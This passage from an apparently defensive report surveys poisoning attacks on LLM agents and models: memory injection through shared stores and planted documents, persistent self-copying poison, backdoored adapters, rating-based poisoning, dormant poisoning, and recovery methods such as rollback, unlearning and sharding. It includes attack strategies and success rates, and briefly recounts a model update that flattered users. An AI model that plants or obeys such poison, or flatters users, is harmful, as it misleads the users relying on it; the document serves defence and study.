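*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with only an ordinary account, but the agents kept one memory for all users and reused earlier solutions as examples. The attacker asked questions that led the agent to confuse one patient or product with another, and the agent saved its own faulty reasoning. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions led to the faulty reasoning. Honest records sometimes diluted the attack. When the number of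 harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but barely changed in an online shop.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls both kinds of attack impractical because the attacker needs access to the store or the agent, which would require the user's credentials. That is a good objection if each user has a private memory, but if all users share one, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needs only their own account.

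Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment is closer to Marta's case, because the attacker controls only a document that the user opens. They wrote a reusable attack text, combined it with 700 pairs of documents and false memories, and tried it on six models. A judge model counted a success only if the saved memory had the meaning the attacker wanted. In a second experiment, they put such memories in the store themselves and tested whether they affected later conversations on a related subject:

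| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a memory meant to change an agent's actions | Used the first kind, once retrieved | Used the second kind, once retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
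| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The rates in the first two columns are for models that operate the memory tool themselves. All the rates were lower with a separate memory manager, at 14–86% for preferences and beliefs and 6–83% for agent actions.

The 60–89% in the last column is the rate that the paper's abstract emphasises, but it leaves out the attacks that failed earlier. The chance that a planted memory takes effect is

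$$P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and agent actions, the overall rate is about $0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60$, or 4%. Across the six models, the reported overall rate is 41–74% for preferences and beliefs and 3–66% for agent actions. Claude does better on agent actions almost entirely because it usually refuses to save the memory.

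These rates are for later conversations on a related subject. On unrelated subjects, the software retrieved the false memory 3–18% of the time, and the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time overall. A false preference for a ferry company would rarely affect the answers to Marta's questions about cooking.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three real assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that real products are vulnerable but can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

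### How long one poisoned text lasts

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single poisoned text through five open-source memory systems. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, met the text in a tool's output during its first task. It then did more ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation. The researchers measured on how many of these later tasks the agent did what the attacker wanted. They also tested poison that another model had revised to suit each memory system, and a harder setting in which the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations:

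| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks affected, original poison | Later tasks affected, revised poison | Later tasks affected in the harder setting |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A network of related facts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, with a core the model always sees | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from conversations | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
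| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the harder setting also mixed four kinds of work, such as banking and travel. But the poison affected every system less in that setting than in the same mixed work without the earlier conversations. Letta changed the most. When its memory started empty, the poison still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, presumably because the poison had entered the core. A new user with an almost empty memory may therefore be the easiest target.

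For Memora in the harder setting, attacks succeeded in only 5.3% of tasks, but those tasks came from 45% of the runs, so nearly half of the simulated users would have experienced at least one successful attack.

The poison also copied itself, because an agent that acted on a poisoned memory often saved a record of what it had done, and that record could trigger the behaviour again. With the revised poison, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one later copy, so deleting only the original memory would not have removed the poison from those sessions.

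### Controls on what the assistant saves and uses

Keeping each user's records strictly separate stops the attack that Dong and colleagues tested. The software, not the model, has to limit every search to the current user's records, so that no wording of a request can retrieve anyone else's. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over the victim's account. They did not test this, and someone who controls an account can do plenty of harm without poisoning its memory.

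Some operators pool memories because agents work better with more examples of solved tasks, and they need to protect the pool like any other shared document store. Screening questions is a poor substitute for keeping users' memories separate. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for malicious questions, using a prompt written for their medical attack. It caught 131 of 135 on one medical dataset and none of 135 in the online shop. A more general prompt caught 53 in the shop but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical questions.

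Separation doesn't stop a web page from writing to Marta's memory through her own assistant. For that, the software should record whether each memory came from her words, a file, a web page or an earlier memory. A memory with several sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ should get the trust level of the least trustworthy one,

$$t(m) = \min_i t(s_i).$$

This rule prevents a stranger's claim from being treated as more trustworthy each time the assistant summarises it. But once Marta has opened a web page, the software may have to treat everything the assistant infers from that conversation as untrusted. The record would also help an operator who deletes a memory find the copies made from it. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unclear how much this would reduce the harm they measured.

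Rehberger recommends that software not call tools automatically once outside text has entered a conversation, or at least let the user decide first. In 2024, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice only after saving the memory. A useful confirmation would show the exact sentence and its source before the software saves it. If the software asks only about memories with an outside source, users will see fewer requests and may read them more carefully. If a link fills in the user's message box, that text should also count as outside text.

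The operator can also instruct the model to ignore any request in a document to save a memory. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a plain instruction stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from saving any of the false preferences and beliefs, and cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 64.2% to 21.0%. It did little for the other four models, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6%. When the researchers also marked outside text as untrusted, GPT-5.5 saved only 1.8%, or 2.6% when they adapted the attack to the defence. With the same combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 68.2%. With an instruction that software had improved automatically, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false memories under the original attack and 64.6% under the adapted one. An operator therefore has to test these defences on the model it uses, against an attacker who knows about them.

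General defences against prompt injection may not be enough either. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, report that existing defences do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. Saving less is therefore a defence, though it makes the agent somewhat less convenient.

When the assistant reads a memory, the software should treat it as information about the user and never as permission to act. If a memory contains an instruction to upload files, the agent then needs the user's approval before uploading them. This limits the damage even if an attacker gets past every control on saving memories, much as OpenAI's fix stopped the leak but not the false memory. It doesn't help against a false preference, which is harmful because the assistant treats it as information about the user.

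An expiry date limits how long a forgotten entry in a user's memory can do harm, but copies have to inherit the original's date, or each use will keep a poisoned entry active for longer. Expiry also gives no protection in the first days after an attack.

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which Microsoft 365 Copilot lets them do in its settings. This works well when dozens of false memories appear at once, but less well for a single false but plausible preference, since few people remember everything they have told an assistant.

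### Personal adapters

An adapter has no list of sentences for the user to check. In a common type, the system adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the narrow side of $A$ and $B$ is 8, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers to a matrix of nearly 17 million, or about 0.4%. Harmful examples in Marta's training data change only $BA$, so the base model's hash still matches.

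In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which gives a rough idea of how many an attacker would need. Adding clean data made little difference, so a long history of honest conversations might not protect Marta's adapter. The experiments did not test personal adapters, though, and the threshold for one could be quite different.

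An outsider would find it hard to get 50 examples into one person's training data directly, but a poisoned memory could produce them. If a false preference affects Marta's answers for months and the operator then trains her adapter on those conversations, the adapter learns from dozens of biased answers. Deleting the memory afterwards would leave the bias in the adapter. No experiment described here tests this route, but each step follows from how such a system works. An operator can block it by training only on text the user wrote or approved, and by leaving out answers that relied on untrusted memories.

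A downloaded adapter carries whatever its maker trained into it, including a backdoor, and a matching hash doesn't rule that out. Some operators combine several adapters by adding them together with weightings:

$$W' = W + \alpha_1 B_1A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2A_2.$$

Setting $\alpha_2$ to one half halves the second adapter's change to the weights, but may not halve the success rate of its backdoor, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. Two harmless adapters can also interact in ways that separate tests did not reveal, so the operator should test the combination as a new model. The operator should also keep the original base and the separate adapters, because nobody can later remove one adapter from the merged $W'$ alone.

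Adapters do have an advantage for testing, because the base model alone is an almost ideal reference for a comparison like Haselhorst and colleagues'. It can't contain poison that only the adapter introduced. The operator can also switch the adapter off to see whether a suspicious answer disappears.

### When only one user is exposed

A private store limits how many people an attack can reach, but one person can still suffer serious harm. Rehberger's false-memory attack exposed everything the victim typed. An attack can also make an agent send a payment to the wrong account, or injure someone by biasing an answer about medicines.

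The harm can also spread through what that person's assistant does. If a programmer's assistant has a false rule in its memory about which software library to use, the wrong library can end up in a product with thousands of users. If the assistant writes to a company's shared documents, the false claim can reach colleagues who never saw the original page. Keeping users' memories separate doesn't prevent this, so the operator has to check the assistant's output as well as what enters its memory.

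Keeping memories separate also doesn't prevent one page from poisoning many of them. If 10,000 people asked their assistants to read a page with planted text, about 6,400 would get the same false memory at 64%, the lowest rate for false preferences among the models that ran their own memory tools. The operator might not notice, because a personalised assistant's answers are supposed to differ between users. Each victim would see only a recommendation that appears to match their tastes.

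## Updating the base and recovering from poisoning

A frozen base model gradually goes out of date. An operator can add a new ferry timetable to a document store, but it is harder to update all of the model's information about programming tools or current events this way, and newer models often perform better. Most operators therefore replace the base eventually. OpenAI made five major updates in under a year to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

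Suppose the operator freezes weights $\theta_0$ and later replaces them with $\theta_1$. Data that arrive in between can't alter $\theta_0$, but the developer may train $\theta_1$ on them. Marta's remark about the number 12 bus could stay in her private memory for months without doing harm, while the conversation it came from goes into the next corpus. Claim A is true of each version, but it doesn't rule out training later versions on data that arrive after the freeze.

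The protection shrinks as updates become more frequent. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that learns from how people use it, with a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. If someone poisoned one checkpoint and nobody noticed for three days, about 14 later checkpoints would have built on it.

Each personal adapter adjusts a particular set of base weights, so the operator usually has to retrain it after updating the base. Retraining gives any poison in that user's history another chance to take effect.

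### Which conversations providers train on

The main rules for three large providers appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, also from March 2026, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* from 2025:

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on conversations unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on them by default, including through the API (the interface for other companies' software); organisations can opt in |
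| Google | Trains on chats while the user's "Keep Activity" setting is on | Doesn't train models outside the customer's own domain on its content without permission |
| Anthropic | Trains on new or resumed chats if the user's setting allows it | Commercial plans and the API fall outside these terms |

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that, on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing is on by default and opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic presents its setting as a choice, which new users make at sign-up. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

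Even when a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off, Google may use feedback they send, along with up to 24 hours of their chats, to improve its models.

These settings protect privacy but do little against poisoning, because an attacker will leave training switched on. A company that keeps its own data out of training may still be using a model trained on other people's conversations, so it should ask about those conversations when it asks the provider about data sources.

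Privacy measures can make poison harder to trace. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. If a developer trains on records like these, it can't easily find everything one attacker contributed.

### Ratings as a way into the shared weights

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse. Nobody had attacked the system, but the case shows that ratings can affect the weights all users share, and that a fault introduced this way can get past a large developer's tests.

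A user can deliberately attack a model through ratings, even though they can't write the answers they rate. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false answer whenever it appears.

A simplified calculation shows why an even chance suits the attacker. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, the user has something to upvote in a share $p$ of attempts. Each upvote can raise the answer's log-probability only in proportion to the room left, $1-p$. The expected effect per attempt is therefore proportional to

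$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = \tfrac12$.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of which were poisoned. The attack used false claims about invented creatures. Given a true and a false statement about these creatures, the model chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. Adding the target question to the attacker's prompts raised this to 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

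For false financial news, the number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. One hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect. With 10,000 ordinary ratings mixed in, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned ratings.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For invented creatures and false news, even 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 had no visible effect. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to plant, and 200 poisoned ratings led the model to write it in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than making it contradict what it has learned.

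Most of these results come from one training method, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimization, which compares pairs of answers, the forced-choice figure was 11% and the open-ended figure 5%. These effects are far smaller than the main results, though the paper describes them as comparable. The researchers also built the rating logs themselves rather than attacking a live service, where a provider may discard suspicious ratings. One person could plausibly submit 200 ratings, but there is much less evidence that a single user can change what a commercial chatbot tells everyone.

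### Models that keep learning after release

Some systems update a model's weights during a conversation. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 hostile conversations to frozen and updating versions of four open models. The updating versions adjusted an adapter after each user message. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the last answer substantially complied with a harmful request. On average, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time against the frozen versions and 47% against the updating ones.

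Most of this difference came from the text the model learned from, since most of the increase disappeared when the model answered the hostile messages but updated its adapter on other text. A filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request. A detector based on perplexity missed every successful attack on the only model for which the paper reports the detector's result. The adapter lasted for only one session, so these attackers could affect only their own conversations. A service that applied such updates to other users' conversations would expose those users too.

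Later training can also activate poison already in the weights. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) studies harmful behaviour that is hidden when a developer releases a model and appears after someone fine-tunes it for another task. In one test with 3,000 fine-tuning steps, the poison became active in 72.0% of cases without a defence and in 0.0% with a defence that previews each update and penalises unsafe ones. Freezing the base keeps this kind of poison dormant, because it needs further training to become active. But an operator who fine-tunes an old base can't rely on the tests it passed before.

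Systems that learn in stages can defend against poisoning by checking each new batch of data against others. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a check of this type works in its mathematical model if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total number of batches. The proof does not cover an attacker who poisons a fixed share of all batches, such as one in ten.

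### What to do when poison turns up

Once an operator suspects poisoning, the order of the work matters, because an update or a deletion made too early can spread the poison or destroy the evidence:

| Step | Poison in a store | Poison in the shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain | Stop new entries and stop retrieving from the suspect source | Stop further training and move users to an earlier model |
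| 2. Find the records | Look up which passages or memories the bad answers used | Trace the behaviour to training examples, then check everything else from the same contributors |
| 3. Delete or roll back | Delete the records and their copies | Return to a version from before the poison arrived |
| 4. Retest | Ask the affected questions again | Ask them again, and repeat the tests for a new base |
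| 5. Retrain if needed | Retrain only parts that learned from the store, such as adapters | Retrain if no clean version exists or the old one is no longer good enough |

OpenAI's response to the flattering model shows how quickly a developer can take the first steps. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which it could do only because it had kept that version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt is a weaker stopgap against poisoning, since an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't write an instruction against it.

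A rollback also has to reach a version from before the poison entered. If the poison entered three versions ago, the previous version has it too. Unless the operator knows which data each version was trained on, it can only test older versions one by one.

Finding only some of the poisoned records is often not enough to remove the effect. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to trace poison from an affected output by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. Any poisoned examples the search misses will go into the next training run. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the effect. The 250-document backdoor gives a rough idea of why. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 250 would remain, which could be enough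 for a backdoor.

Retesting takes more than a few attempts. If a behaviour fails to appear in $N$ independent attempts, its rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Thirty clean answers rule out only rates above roughly 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 300. For a backdoor, these attempts must include the trigger.

Deletion can be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison* demonstrates an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker adds harmful examples along with others that mask them, then asks the developer to delete the masking ones. The attack takes effect when the developer complies. An operator should therefore test a model again after removing training data, even if the removal seemed to be an ordinary privacy request.

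### Trying to unlearn the poison

Deleting a record from a store ends its direct effect, but deleting a training example doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to make such a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, using less computation than retraining.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The researchers conclude that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining".

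The tests gave the methods a list containing only poisoned examples, as *Position* (2026) points out, so an incomplete search doesn't explain these failures. The paper attributes the difficulty to the difference between memorised text and behaviour that a model derives from its data. A method may stop the model from reproducing a poisoned page without removing the behaviour the model learned from it.

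*MUBox* (2025) trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, up to 5,000 of them poisoned, and found that success in removing the poison's effects varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when removing 2,500 examples but not when removing 5,000.

Unlearning usually works less well when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports one exception, in which the Selective Synaptic Dampening method removed a backdoor triggered by an image patch when only 10% of the manipulated examples were known. The work cited here includes no comparable result for a large assistant, so an operator should treat unlearning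 as a stopgap and an unlearned model as untested.

### Retraining only part of a model

Retraining would take less computation if each document affected only a small part of the system. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) designed a method for this, called SISA, in *Machine Unlearning*. Like partition voting, SISA trains a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard, and combines their predictions by vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model before each slice. To delete a record, the developer returns to the version saved before that record's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

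Unlike most unlearning methods, SISA removes the deleted record's influence, because it retrains the model without that record. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model recovered most of the lost accuracy, but any poison in that model then affects every shard.

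Bourtoule and colleagues built SISA for people who want their personal data deleted, and they explicitly left poisoning out. The savings depend on having few records to remove. If $K$ poisoned documents fall at random among $S$ shards, the average number of shards that contain at least one is

$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right].$$

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Poisoned documents | Shards to retrain, on average |
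|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 250 | 20.0 |

This fits the researchers' finding that sharding stops saving time at about three deletion requests per shard, which is 60 for 20 shards. With the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, the chance that a given shard contains none is

$$0.95^{250} \approx 0.0000027,$$

or about 3 in a million. The developer would have to retrain all 20 models. Saved slices would help very little, because each shard would contain 12 or 13 poisoned documents, and the first would turn up on average about 7% of the way through its data.

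Sharding works better if all the poison from one source lands in the same shard, which a developer could arrange by assigning data by contributor or website. An attacker using one source could then corrupt only one model out of 20. The others would outvote it, and the developer would retrain only that model to recover. An attacker with accounts in every shard would defeat this defense. For large language models, SISA also has the same main drawback as partition voting, because each model needs more text than one shard contains.

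Grouping data by date needs no voting. Suppose a developer trains one model on user data in twelve monthly batches and saves the weights before each batch. If only the ninth batch was poisoned, the developer can restore the weights saved before it and repeat the last four batches without the poison, which is a third of the work.

### A checklist for user data that will enter a new base

Before training a new base on conversations or ratings, a developer can prepare for a later recovery:

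1. Hold the data back for a fixed period, such as a month. This gives users time to report false answers and staff time to find groups of fake accounts. A five-hour training cycle leaves almost no time for either.
2. Cap each person's contributions, as for instruction examples. One hundred poisoned ratings had a measurable effect in Hillel and colleagues' forced-choice tests, so the cap should be well below that.
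3. Record where each example came from. The record should include the date, a code for the contributor, the model version that wrote the answer, and any web pages, documents or memories that it used. A code in place of a name lets the developer find one person's contributions without showing reviewers who that person is.
4. Keep several earlier versions, each with its test results, the list of its training data, and the search program and adapters that worked with it. The operator should rehearse switching back to one of them before it has to do so in an emergency.
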